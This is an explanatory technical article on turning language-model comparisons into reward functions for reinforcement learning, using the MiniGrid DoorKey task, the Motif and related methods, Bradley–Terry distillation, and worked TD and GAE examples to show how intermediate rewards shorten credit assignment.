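# Language-model preferences as reward models for reinforcement learning, and how they shorten credit assignment

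## Delayed reward and temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, without being shown the correct moves. Learning works best when the reward follows soon after the action that earned it. In many tasks, though, the reward comes only when the agent finishes the job, perhaps hundreds of steps after the decision that made success possible.

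Since about 2023, researchers have tried to address delayed reward by using a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text, like those behind chatbots) as a judge. They show the model two situations from a task, ask which is closer to the goal, and turn many such answers into a reward that the agent receives along the way. Whether this should help depends on how an agent learns from delayed reward, and the theory of that is decades old.

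### The DoorKey task

MiniGrid is an open-source collection of small grid worlds for reinforcement learning. Each tile holds at most one object, such as a wall, door, key or goal, and a key unlocks a door of its own colour (*Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives*, 2019). In the 16-by-16 version of MiniGrid's DoorKey task, a wall with a single door splits the grid into two rooms, with the key in the left room and the goal in the right (*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees*, 2026). The agent has to pick up the key, unlock the door and reach the goal.

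The Farama Foundation's documentation page *Door Key* lists seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens the door) and done. Drop and done have no use in this task. The agent sees only a 7-by-7 block of the grid, with each tile given as three numbers for the kind of object, its colour and its state (a door can be open, closed or locked). It also receives the direction it faces and a line of text, "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". An episode, which is one attempt at the task, ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps.

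The reward is 0 for failure and 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps) for success, so a quick success earns nearly 1 and a last-moment one earns 0.1. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) describes the reward in its own key-and-door grid world simply as +1 for reaching the goal. This simplification makes little difference, because the agent gets no reward until the end under either rule. Collecting the key and unlocking the door earn nothing, as *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states for a close variant of the task.

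A reward like this is *sparse*, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere and typically +1 only when the agent reaches the goal. A *dense* reward also arrives at many points before the goal. In DoorKey, it might arrive when the agent picks up the key and when it opens the door. These are *intermediate events*, steps the task depends on before the goal. The Farama Foundation warns that the sparse reward makes DoorKey difficult for classical algorithms. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys the training of language models by reinforcement learning and finds the same problem there, since a single reward at the end gives little information about which word, reasoning step or tool call caused it.

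### States, returns and values

The *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. In DoorKey, it consists of the position of every object, the agent's position and direction, whether the agent holds the key, and whether the door is open. An *observation* is the part of the state the agent sees, here the 7-by-7 view. The agent chooses an *action* according to its *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then returns a *reward* (one number) and a new state. $S_t$ is the state at step $t$, $A_t$ is the action, and $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows it.

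The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly a reward loses weight with delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of +1 received 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the current return.

A *value function* gives the expected return from each state, on the assumption that the agent goes on following a given policy $\pi$:

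$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

In DoorKey, the same square of floor should have a higher value when the agent stands on it with the key than without. If the agent already had an accurate value function for a competent policy, it would need no reward for picking up the key, because the rise in value at the pickup would be a sufficient signal. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe value functions as a way to estimate how good an action was before its reward arrives. But the agent has to learn the value function too, from only the reward at the goal.

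### The temporal-difference update

The obvious way to learn values is to wait. The agent plays out the episode, adds up the return that actually followed each state, and moves its estimate for that state towards the total. This is the Monte Carlo method. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning* updates after every step instead. In its simplest form, one-step TD, the agent keeps an estimate $V$ of the value function and changes it as follows:

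$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,\big]$$

$V(S_t)$ is the old estimate for the state the agent has just left. The *TD target*, $R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1})$, is a newer estimate of the same quantity, made of the reward just received plus the discounted estimated value of the new state. The *TD error*, usually written $\delta_t$, is the target minus the old estimate, which is the whole expression in square brackets. The *step size* $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. Updating one estimate using another, here $V(S_{t+1})$, is called *bootstrapping*.

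The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates this with a commuter predicting the drive home. The reward is minutes elapsed, with no discounting, so the value of a place is the expected time still to go. On leaving the highway, the driver expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a truck, she expects another 10, so the target for her first estimate is 10 + 10 = 20 and the TD error is 5. After ten more minutes she turns into her own street and expects 3 more, so the estimate she made behind the truck was too low by 3. She gets home 3 minutes later, an error of 0. A Monte Carlo learner would have waited until she got home, found that the drive from the highway took 23 minutes, and recorded one error of 8. The TD errors add up to the same 8, but they are available earlier and each belongs to a particular stretch of road.

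The commuter has something a new DoorKey agent lacks, namely rough but sensible estimates at every point of the journey. Suppose the agent starts with $V = 0$ everywhere. Until it first reaches the goal, every reward is 0 and every estimate is 0, so every TD error is exactly 0 and it learns nothing at all. On its first success one-step TD changes a single number, the value of the state just before the goal. The state before that one can change only on a later visit, when its successor has a positive value to pass back. The pickup sits near the far end of this chain. (A neural network that estimates the values of similar states together can spread the news faster than a table can, though it may also spread it to the wrong states.)

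### Carrying reward back over several steps

Several standard methods move reward back faster than one state at a time. An *n-step return* builds its target from the next $n$ actual rewards plus an estimated value, $\gamma^n V(S_{t+n})$. With $n = 10$, a first success changes the values of the last ten states instead of only the last one. *Eligibility traces* get a similar effect while the episode is still running. Each state the agent visits gets a marker that fades by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ per step, where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1, and each new TD error updates all the marked states in proportion to their current markers. At $\lambda = 0$ this reduces to one-step TD, and at $\lambda = 1$ it matches Monte Carlo. The lecture slides *Eligibility Traces* show both methods on a random walk over 19 states, where intermediate values of $n$ and $\lambda$ gave the most accurate predictions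 over the first ten episodes.

*Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), due to Schulman and colleagues, applies the same idea to the choice of actions. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average from that state; training raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. GAE estimates the advantage as a fading sum of the TD errors that follow the action:

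$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the sum collapses to the actual discounted return minus $V(S_t)$, much as the commuter's errors added up to 8. That estimate is unbiased however poor $V$ is, but it is noisy because it mixes the effect of this action with the effects of every random choice the agent made afterwards. At $\lambda = 0$ only the immediate TD error counts, so the estimate is much less noisy but only as good as $V$. This is a serious problem for a new agent in DoorKey, whose $V$ is wrong nearly everywhere. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise, because more data averages noise away, but a biased estimate can lead the agent to settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

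A high $\lambda$ carries the goal reward back to the pickup at once but adds a lot of noise, while a low $\lambda$ passes it back only as $V$ improves state by state. Discounting also weakens the effect of later rewards on earlier actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a TD error 50 steps after an action counts for about 5% of its size in that action's advantage, and one 100 steps after the action counts for about 0.2%.

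### Exploration and credit assignment

Two different things make DoorKey hard, and it is easy to run them together.

*Exploration* is the problem of finding the reward at all. An untrained agent picks more or less at random among seven actions. To succeed, it must happen to choose "pick up" while facing the key, reach the door and choose "toggle" while facing it, then cross the second room to one particular square before time runs out. Nearly every episode fails, and every failed episode gets a reward of 0. The learning rule therefore receives the same reward whether the agent spun on the spot or fetched the key, opened the door and ran out of time two squares short of the goal.

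*Credit assignment* starts once exploration has succeeded. The agent has reached the goal once, after a long and mostly aimless walk, and received a reward of +1. The problem is to work out which actions deserve credit for it. A person would point to picking up the key and toggling the door, plus the moves that led to them, but the learning rule has only the sequence of states and the final reward. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, break this kind of task into five subgoals (go to the key, pick it up, go to the door, unlock it, go to the reward) and observe that early in training a long string of random moves can separate one useful action from the next.

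Schulman and colleagues offer a way to make the problem precise. For an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, they ask how much that choice changes the expected reward $l$ steps later:

$$\chi(l; s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[\,r_{t+l} \mid s_t, a_t\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,r_{t+l} \mid s_t\,]$$

Here $r_{t+l}$ is the reward for the action taken $l$ steps after $a_t$. Credit assignment is hard when this quantity differs from zero only at large $l$, as it does for the pickup, which brings no reward for dozens of steps and then makes success possible. The formula also shows how the two problems make each other worse. The expectations depend on the agent's current policy, and an agent that has not learned to use a key will rarely reach the goal even while holding one, so the pickup is worth very little under that policy. Its value grows only as the agent gets better at the steps that follow, which takes repeated successes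 that an agent with poor exploration does not get.

A researcher can still separate finding the goal from assigning credit by giving the agent recordings of successful episodes, so that it only has to learn which actions mattered. Pignatelli and colleagues also isolate credit assignment: they have language models judge single recorded moves from a key-and-door game, so no agent has to find anything. Ordinary training runs are harder to interpret. Reward at the key gives the learning rule an early signal, but it also draws the agent back to the key, from where it will find the door by chance more often. If an agent with dense reward learns DoorKey faster than one without, either or both effects could be responsible.

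### What the language model already knows

People find DoorKey trivial because they know what keys are for, but an agent that starts from scratch has to learn this through the slow process above. Its observation represents the key as an arbitrary number, and the instruction to use the key to open the door is meaningless to it. A language model's training text contains many examples of keys opening doors, so the model can apply this knowledge to a description or picture of the grid before the agent has reached the goal even once. When Klissarov and colleagues built a reward function from a model's comparisons in their key-and-door world, the function marked both picking up the key and opening the door as important steps towards the goal.

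This knowledge has limits. In four other domains, including web tasks and the dungeon game NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues asked models to distinguish the true next observation from a random one, and to identify which action had led from one observation to the next. The models did rather badly at both. But a reward function depends on recognising progress, for example that an agent with a key is further along than an agent without one, and this seems to be a different and easier skill than knowing which button to press.

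## From a language model's comparisons to a reward function

Reinforcement learning needs a number at every step, so a judgement that one situation is closer to the goal than another has to be converted into a numerical reward. Researchers developed the standard method for human judges, before the language models existed. A person compares pairs of situations or short clips of behaviour, a statistical model turns the choices into scores, and the agent learns to maximise the scores. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) traces this line of work from an agent that gathered people's preferences in an online chat environment in 2001, through the agents that Christiano and colleagues trained on Atari games in 2017, to the training of chatbots. Human labels are expensive, so chatbot developers began to collect some labels from language models instead. *Motif* makes the same substitution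 for an agent in NetHack. Klissarov and colleagues use essentially the same design in their 2024 paper, which includes the key-and-door world.

### Collecting observations and choosing pairs

The first step is to collect observations. These don't have to include actions or rewards, so videos of people playing would work. For Motif, Klissarov and colleagues trained an ordinary NetHack agent on the game score for a billion steps, saved 100 episodes at every 100 million steps, and did this ten times. That gave about 10 million observations, from which they drew 500,000 pairs.

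A reward function can learn about open doors from the labels only if some of the observations show one, and an agent that moves at random in DoorKey almost never gets that far. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is close to circular, because collecting varied observations often takes an agent that has already learned from a workable reward, which is what the method should supply. One remedy is to label the agent's own experience while it trains. Motif also tolerates a poorer collection of observations. When its developers removed pairs from the highest-scoring episodes, or from both the best and the worst, performance barely dropped until about 100,000 pairs remained, and it collapsed only at a few tens of thousands.

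The pairs come from random points within episodes, so the language model can compare an agent that has the key with one that doesn't. If it compared only finished attempts, its labels would mainly separate successes from failures, which the sparse reward already does, and would contain little about the steps in between. Language-model training has a corresponding distinction between outcome-based reward models, which judge the final result, and process-based ones, which judge the steps along the way.

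Random pairing is still wasteful. If the agent holds the key in 5% of the stored observations, only 9.5% of random pairs compare an observation with the key to one without (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). Nearly all the rest compare two observations without it. Removing duplicate observations before pairing is an obvious way to reduce this waste, but when Zheng and colleagues tried it in NetHack, the agent failed to learn. About 70,000 distinct messages remained, each equally likely to be selected. They suspect that messages like the blank one caused the failure. The agent sees the blank message very often, so its score has to be right, but with duplicates removed it appeared in only a tiny share of the comparisons.

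### What the language model sees

NetHack prints a short message on 10–20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!", and Motif shows the language model only these messages. This takes little compute, and the messages are easy for the model to judge. But a message describes an event rather than the agent's overall state, so "You kill the newt!" gets the same score whether the agent is healthy or nearly dead. If DoorKey had such messages, "you pick up the key" would score well at the pickup, but no message would show that the agent still has the key during the next fifty steps.

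Comparing whole observations avoids this. In the 2024 experiments, for example, the model compared the HTML of web pages or descriptions of a Wordle game. A text version of a DoorKey state might read "the agent holds the yellow key; the door is locked". But someone has to write the program that produces such text, and some situations are hard to put into words. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, give the example of a robot handling cloth or rope. They show camera images to a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, and assume that the images reveal how well the task is going.

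A still image of a robot arm near an object does not show whether the arm is approaching or retreating, as Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*. Their language model compares ten-step segments written out as coordinates. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses the first, middle and last frames of each segment, as a compromise between detail and the number of images to process.

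Comparing sequences makes the later training step harder. The usual formula adds up the scores of all the states in a segment, so a label shows that one ten-step segment was preferred to another, but not which states were responsible. Training the reward model therefore still involves a small credit-assignment problem.

### The question and the answer

The 2024 paper's prompt for web tasks is typical. It introduces two page descriptions and states the task. The model must first analyze what each description means, using only the information in it, and then compare the two. Finally, it must decide which is more likely to make some progress towards the goal and answer 1, 2 or None in a fixed form.

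The Wordle prompt first asks the model to recall what it knows about the game and its goal. It also explains that black marks a letter that is not in the word, yellow a letter in the wrong place and green a letter in the right place. The NetHack prompt tells the model to favour agents that raise the game score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. The prompt for simulated robot tasks asks whether each image satisfies the task on its own, whereas the others ask for a comparison. The preference presumably follows from the two answers.

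Asking for an analysis before the verdict is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which often improves a model's answers. The analysis can still contain mistakes even when the verdict is reasonable. In one example from the Motif paper, Llama 2, the language model that labelled Motif's pairs, compared "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." with "It's solid stone." It chose the first, partly because the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, but in NetHack that message refers to stairs going up.

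A program then searches the answer for the verdict, allowing for small variations in format. If it finds none, it queries the model once more, and it drops the pair if the second answer has no verdict either. With most of Motif's prompts, about 90% of answers contained a usable verdict. When the two messages are identical, as in 5–10% of pairs, the program records "neither" without querying the model. Wang and colleagues instead query the model twice for every pair, first for a free-form analysis of the two images and then, with that analysis included in the prompt, for the label alone.

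Researchers have also asked language models for scores, such as a mark out of five, but Wang and colleagues argue that these raw scores are noisy and inconsistent, while a comparison only requires the model to judge which of two things is better. Zheng and colleagues tried an even simpler method, asking the model whether a single message is helpful or not. In NetHack, comparing pairs brought no significant gain over this method, although a yes-or-no label cannot distinguish finding a few gold pieces from finding hundreds. Zheng and colleagues expect comparisons to be more useful where observations are more varied.

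Methods also differ in how they treat pairs labelled "neither". Motif keeps them. Wang and colleagues leave them out of training, as does *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024), which applies the same labelling to a fixed dataset. The right choice probably depends on what the label means. It is informative if the two situations are equally good, because their scores should then match, but if the model could not distinguish them, pulling the scores together may be a mistake.

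### Asking twice with the order swapped

Tu and colleagues encountered this second problem with robot tasks. Early in training, both segments in a pair usually show a robot failing, and it is hard to tell which failure is better. On a button-pressing task, labels from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, agreed with the task's own reward only 58.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. So they ask about every pair twice, reversing the segments the second time, and keep the label only if both answers pick the same segment. This raised accuracy on the button task to 64.8%. In their full method, the check discards 34–38% of pairs, depending on the task.

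The gain is about what one would expect. When two answers contradict each other, one is right and the other is wrong, so the labels on these pairs are 50% accurate on average. If 37% of the labels are of this kind, removing them from a set that is 58.2% accurate overall leaves the rest about 63% accurate, close to the measured figure.

Tu and colleagues also tried keeping the contradictory pairs as ties, but this harmed the reward model. To get clearer contrasts, they have the language model write an improved version of the better segment in a pair, and add both to the training data with the improved version labelled the winner. With this addition, label accuracy on the button task rose to 72.3%. They attribute the rise to the better and more varied behaviour the agent then produced.

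Swapping the order of the pair doubles the number of requests and catches only errors that come from chance or from that order. Klissarov and colleagues noticed in the Motif paper that Llama 2 has some bias towards longer messages. A judge with that bias would choose the longer message in either order and pass the check.

### Why the language model does not judge every step

Consulting the language model at every step would be far too slow, though in principle it would let the agent skip the rest of the pipeline. Motif's agents train for two billion steps. On the code page for *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues estimate that the largest Llama 2 model needs about 72 GPU-hours to label 100,000 pairs, or 2.6 seconds of GPU time per pair. One comparison per step would take 1.44 million GPU-hours, or about 164 years on a single GPU.

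Even a smaller, newer model is too slow to label every message. Zheng and colleagues ran one with 8 billion parameters on its own GPU while their agent trained at around 30,000 steps per second. The model labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of the total, in the time the agent took two billion steps.

So researchers collect a limited number of labels and train a small network to reproduce the judgements, a step they call distillation. The network takes one observation and returns one number, the *state score*. It is fast enough to run at every step, and it can score observations that the language model never labelled. Zheng and colleagues tested how much this second property matters by discarding 99% of their helpful-or-not labels. An agent that looked up stored labels then did much worse, while one with a trained network did about as well as before.

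### From labels to state scores

The network's training rests on a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write $r_\phi(o)$ for the state score of observation $o$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The predicted probability that the judge prefers $o_1$ to $o_2$ is

$$P_\phi[o_1 \succ o_2] = \frac{e^{r_\phi(o_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(o_1)} + e^{r_\phi(o_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_\phi(o_1) - r_\phi(o_2))}}$$

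Equal scores give 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as $o_1$ pulls ahead. Training adjusts $\phi$ to minimise a *cross-entropy loss*, which is large when the network gave a low probability to the label that the language model actually chose. Write $p$ for the predicted probability $P_\phi[o_1 \succ o_2]$, so that $1-p$ is the probability that the judge prefers $o_2$. The loss in the Motif paper then charges each labelled pair

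$$\ell = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if the label is first} \\ -\log(1-p) & \text{if the label is second} \\ -\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p) & \text{if the label is neither} \end{cases}$$

The full loss is the average of $\ell$ over all labelled pairs. A "neither" counts as half a vote for each side, and it costs least when the two scores are equal. (The 2024 paper prints this loss without the minus sign and with one logarithm missing. These must be misprints, because minimising the printed version would push scores the wrong way.)

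As an example, suppose that the language model compares agents with the key to agents without it many times, and prefers the agent with the key in 75% of cases. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 75%. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores, this means

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = 0.75, \qquad \Delta = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

For a situation that wins 95% of its comparisons, the gap is $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$. A tie counts as half a vote for each situation, so 60% for the first, 10% for the second and 30% "neither" also gives a gap of 1.10. If one situation wins every time, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so the gap grows until training stops or the network can fit no better.

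Gaps also add up. Suppose an open door beats a key in hand 75% of the time, and a key in hand beats empty hands 75% of the time. The combined gap is 2.20, so the network predicts that an open door beats empty hands 90% of the time, even if the language model never made that comparison.

The gap therefore measures how consistently the judge prefers one situation to another, not how much progress lies between them. If the descriptions give the distance to the goal, the judge might always pick the situation where the agent is one tile closer, which would produce a very large gap. Opening the door could produce a small gap if the description mentions the door in a way that the judge often misses.

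The labels also do not fix a zero point. Adding 10 to every score leaves the differences between scores, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The comparisons therefore do not determine whether an ordinary situation should be worth −5, 0 or +5 per step, but an agent that receives this reward at every step may behave very differently in the three cases.

### Motif's threshold and counts

Motif does not pay the agent the raw score. It first settles the zero point and the scale by convention, subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation. It then calculates the reward for a message $m$ as

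$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \mathbb{1}[\,r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon\,] \cdot \frac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}}$$

The first factor is 1 when the score reaches the threshold $\epsilon$, the median score, and 0 otherwise. $N(m)$ is the number of times the message has appeared so far in the episode, and $\beta$ is 3.

The threshold reduces noise by giving zero reward to every message in the lower half of the ranking, so the language model's mistakes in comparing two dull messages no longer affect the agent. It also removes some real information. The lowest-scoring messages in the Motif paper include several about kicking a pet and one about collapsing under a heavy load. The threshold gives these the same zero reward as uninformative messages, so the agent gets no penalty for them.

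The count reduces the reward for repeated messages. The agent receives the full reward the first time it triggers a message, one eighth of that the second time and one twenty-seventh the third. Even if it triggers the same message forever, the repeats together add only about 20% to the first reward.

In the game-score task, Motif failed without this correction. Llama 2 favours interacting with armour and weapons, which is sensible in NetHack, but the agent's action set did not let it use them. The agent looped endlessly, pursuing things it could not achieve. Other settings mattered much less, and performance held up across a wide range of thresholds and of exponents above zero.

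Counting works in NetHack because the game repeats its messages word for word, whereas two camera images are rarely identical. In the 2024 paper, Klissarov and colleagues tried to do without counts by showing the language model pairs of sequences and changing the prompt to steer it away from repetitive ones. This performed about as well in NetHack, but only when labelling continued during training and the reward could depend on earlier observations as well as the current one. (Motif's counts also make the reward depend on the past, since the same message pays less the second time.)

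The last step is ordinary reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent receives a weighted sum of the new reward and the task's own reward:

$$r_{\text{total}} = \alpha_1\, r_{\text{int}} + \alpha_2\, r_{\text{task}}$$

Motif sets $\alpha_1$ to 0.1. It sets $\alpha_2$ to 0.1 when the task is to maximise the game score, and to 10 when the task reward is sparse. In some experiments $\alpha_2$ is zero, so the agent learns from the language model's judgements alone. In the game-score task, this agent outscored one trained on the score itself. *MaestroMotif*, a later system, starts from written descriptions of several skills, uses a language model's feedback to build a separate reward for each, and then combines the trained skills into longer behaviours.

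## Why reward at the key and the door shortens credit assignment

A reward function trained on a language model's comparisons should score an agent with the key above one without it, and an open door above a closed one. The agent then gets reward partway through the task. TD learning carries each reward back through the states that came before it, and a reward at the key crosses fewer states to reach the start of the task than a reward at the goal does.

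### A 12-step path

Suppose the agent always solves DoorKey with the same 12 steps. It picks up the key on step 4, opens the door on step 8 and reaches the goal on step 12. $S_0$ is the starting state, and $S_i$ is the state after step $i$. The agent uses one-step TD with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a step size of 1, so each update sets a state's value estimate equal to its target. All estimates start at 0, and the agent updates them in the order it visits the states.

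With a reward of +1 only at the goal, the first successful episode raises a single estimate, $V(S_{11})$, to 1. In the second successful episode, the agent uses that value to update $V(S_{10})$ to 0.99. Positive estimates spread back one state per successful episode, so $V(S_0)$ first becomes positive on the 12th.

If the agent also receives a reward of +1 for picking up the key and another for opening the door, the first episode changes three estimates, $V(S_3)$, $V(S_7)$ and $V(S_{11})$. All three rewards then propagate backward in parallel, and the reward from the key reaches the starting state on the fourth episode.

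| Successful episodes so far | $V(S_0)$ with reward at the goal only | $V(S_0)$ with reward at key, door and goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 7 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 8 to 11 | 0 | 1.90 |
| 12 or more | 0.90 | 2.80 |

The starting state still needs 12 episodes to reach its full value, because the goal reward must propagate back through as many steps as before. But from the fourth episode on, the agent has a reason to prefer moves that lead to the key. If the language model had preferred a useless object instead, that misleading signal would have reached the starting state just as quickly, and the goal reward would have arrived too late to offset it during the first 11 episodes.

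In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) define the *reward horizon* as, roughly, the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback on the first of them. In the example, rewards at the key and the door shorten the horizon from 12 to 4. Laud and DeJong also give a learning algorithm for which the number of episodes grows exponentially with the reward horizon but does not depend on the total number of states. For that algorithm, even a modest cut in the horizon greatly reduces the number of episodes.

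In ordinary TD learning, the number of episodes saved depends on the step size. A step size of 1 is unusual, because it makes the agent forget everything but the latest episode. With a step size of 0.1, the goal reward needs about 117 successful episodes to bring $V(S_0)$ to half its final value, while the key's reward makes half of its own contribution after 37. The ratio is still about three to one. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) make a much stronger claim, that the number of updates TD needs to correct its estimates is exponential in the delay. On the 12-step path, however, the number of episodes grows only in proportion to the delay, because every episode visits the same states.

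The agent could also avoid the problem by updating the states in reverse order or by using Monte Carlo updates. Either method would carry the goal reward back to the start after one successful episode. This has no drawback on a fixed path, but when the agent's moves are partly random, long-range updates pass on noise along with the reward.

### What failed episodes can teach

The table counts successful episodes, but the agent gets the reward at the key whether or not the episode succeeds. If a new agent picks up the key and then runs out of time, it learns nothing from that episode under sparse reward. With a reward at the key, $V(S_3)$ rises just as it would in a successful episode. The starting state gets its first positive value on the fourth episode that reaches the key, even if the agent has never opened the door.

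Reward at the key can help far more by appearing in more episodes than by shortening the path. An untrained agent might pick up the key in one episode out of 10 and reach the goal in one out of 1,000. If its behaviour did not change in the meantime, it would need about 40 episodes to get a first signal back to the start with reward at the key, and about 12,000 without it. The shorter path accounts for a factor of 3 in this 300-fold difference, and the more frequent reward accounts for the other factor of 100.

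RUDDER moves the reward at the end of an episode to the steps that caused it, keeping the total the same. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best way to do this, for a given policy, is to reward each action by the change in expected return it causes. Suppose the agent succeeds 10% of the time from the start, 40% of the time once it has the key, and 70% of the time once the door is open. With no discounting, the ideal reward is then 0.3 at the key, 0.3 at the door and 0.3 at the goal, with the remaining 0.1 at the first step. When rewards are redistributed this way, the expected future reward is always zero, so the agent can judge an action by averaging the reward that immediately follows it.

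Reward from a language model differs from this ideal in two ways. RUDDER learns where to move the reward by predicting the returns of completed episodes, so it needs some successes to learn from, while a language model can guess where reward belongs before the first success. RUDDER also takes reward back when an attempt fails. In the example, an agent that fetches the key and then runs out of time receives 0.4 for the key and loses 0.4 at the end. The language model's reward is added to the task's own, and the agent keeps it even if the attempt fails. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also observe that methods that leave the original reward in place can still learn exponentially slowly. These methods include potential-based shaping, which rewards the agent for changes in a state's score. The table shows the same limitation, since the full value took 12 episodes under either reward.

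### The effect on advantage estimates

Many current agents learn from GAE's advantage estimates, which give less weight to TD errors that come longer after the action. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a TD error's weight is about 0.54 after 10 steps and about 0.05 after 50.

For example, an agent might turn towards the key 10 steps before picking it up and 50 steps before reaching the goal. If the agent is untrained, its value estimates are all near 0, so each TD error is roughly the reward at that step. A reward of +1 at the goal then adds 0.05 to the estimated advantage of the turn, while a reward of +1 at the key adds 0.54, nearly 12 times as much. The agent's random choices along the way add noise to this estimate, which makes a contribution as small as 0.05 hard to detect.

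Schulman and colleagues' rule of thumb is that GAE gives little weight to TD errors much more than $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps away, which is about 17 steps at these settings. Reward at the key and the door helps most when it breaks a long task into stretches of about this length. If the agent started 100 steps from the key in a very large grid, the key's reward would have almost as little effect on the advantage estimates for the first moves as the goal's reward.

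This benefit shrinks as the agent's value function improves, because the rise in estimated value when the agent picks up the key then provides a learning signal. Schulman and colleagues show that shaping the reward with a perfect value function makes each action's entire effect on expected reward immediate. They suggest that a good approximation should partly achieve this. A language model's scores may therefore be most useful as a substitute for a value function the agent has not yet learned.

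Klissarov and colleagues develop this idea in an appendix to their 2024 paper, using a 2021 method called heuristic-guided reinforcement learning. A *heuristic* $h(s)$ is a rough guess at the value of each state, which here would come from the language model. The agent solves an altered task with a new reward and a smaller discount factor:

$$\tilde r(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + (1-m)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\,h(s_{t+1})\,], \qquad \tilde\gamma = m\gamma$$

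The setting $m$ lies between 0 and 1. The paper writes it as $\lambda$, but it is not the $\lambda$ of GAE. At $m = 1$, the agent faces the original task without the heuristic. At $m = 0$, it looks only one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that. For values in between, it looks more than one step ahead but less far than in the original task. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $m = 0.9$, the new discount factor is 0.891, and rewards begin to fade beyond about 9 steps, compared with about 100 in the original task.

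A smaller $m$ makes credit assignment easier but makes the agent more dependent on the heuristic. If $h$ were the true optimal value function, the altered task would have the same solution as the original. Otherwise, the possible error depends on the largest gap between $h$ and the optimal values. This is a problem for scores trained on comparisons, because the labels don't determine the scores' zero point or how they relate to expected reward, so a reward function can rank every situation correctly and still be far from the optimal values. Klissarov and colleagues also recommend retraining the heuristic on the agent's recent experience, because it otherwise becomes outdated as the agent reaches new situations.

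### Dense rewards that do not help

Adding reward before the goal does not always make credit assignment easier. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues against treating sparsity as the source of the difficulty, because a designer can make a sparse reward dense without changing the best policy or easing credit assignment. In a task of fixed length, for example, adding 1 to the reward at every step gives the agent no new information about what to do.

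*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) tested several kinds of dense reward on a chain of 60 states. The agent starts at the left end, can move left or right, and has to reach the right end. It learns by Q-learning, a form of TD learning that estimates the value of each action in each state. The paper compares rewards by their *subjective discount*, which it defines as the smallest discount factor at which an agent maximising the reward would still head for the goal. When the subjective discount is lower, the agent doesn't have to look as far ahead.

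| Reward on the 60-state chain | Subjective discount | Approximate steps of lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| +1 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.924 | 13 |
| The same, but −0.7 at each of 19 evenly spaced subgoals | 0.951 | 20 |
| The same, but subgoal rewards that rise towards the goal | 0.823 | 6 |
| A separate, carefully chosen reward for every state | 0.213 | 1 |

The last column gives the horizon for each discount factor $\tilde\gamma$, using the usual rule $1/(1-\tilde\gamma)$. With equal rewards at the subgoals, the agent had to look further ahead than with no subgoals, and it learned more slowly. This makes sense, because an agent between two equal subgoals gains as much by going back as by going on. When the rewards rose towards the goal, the agent learned significantly faster than with equal ones. Sowerby and colleagues also tried a second reward with a separate value for every state. This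 one left almost no difference in value between the best action and the next best, and the agent did much worse with it.

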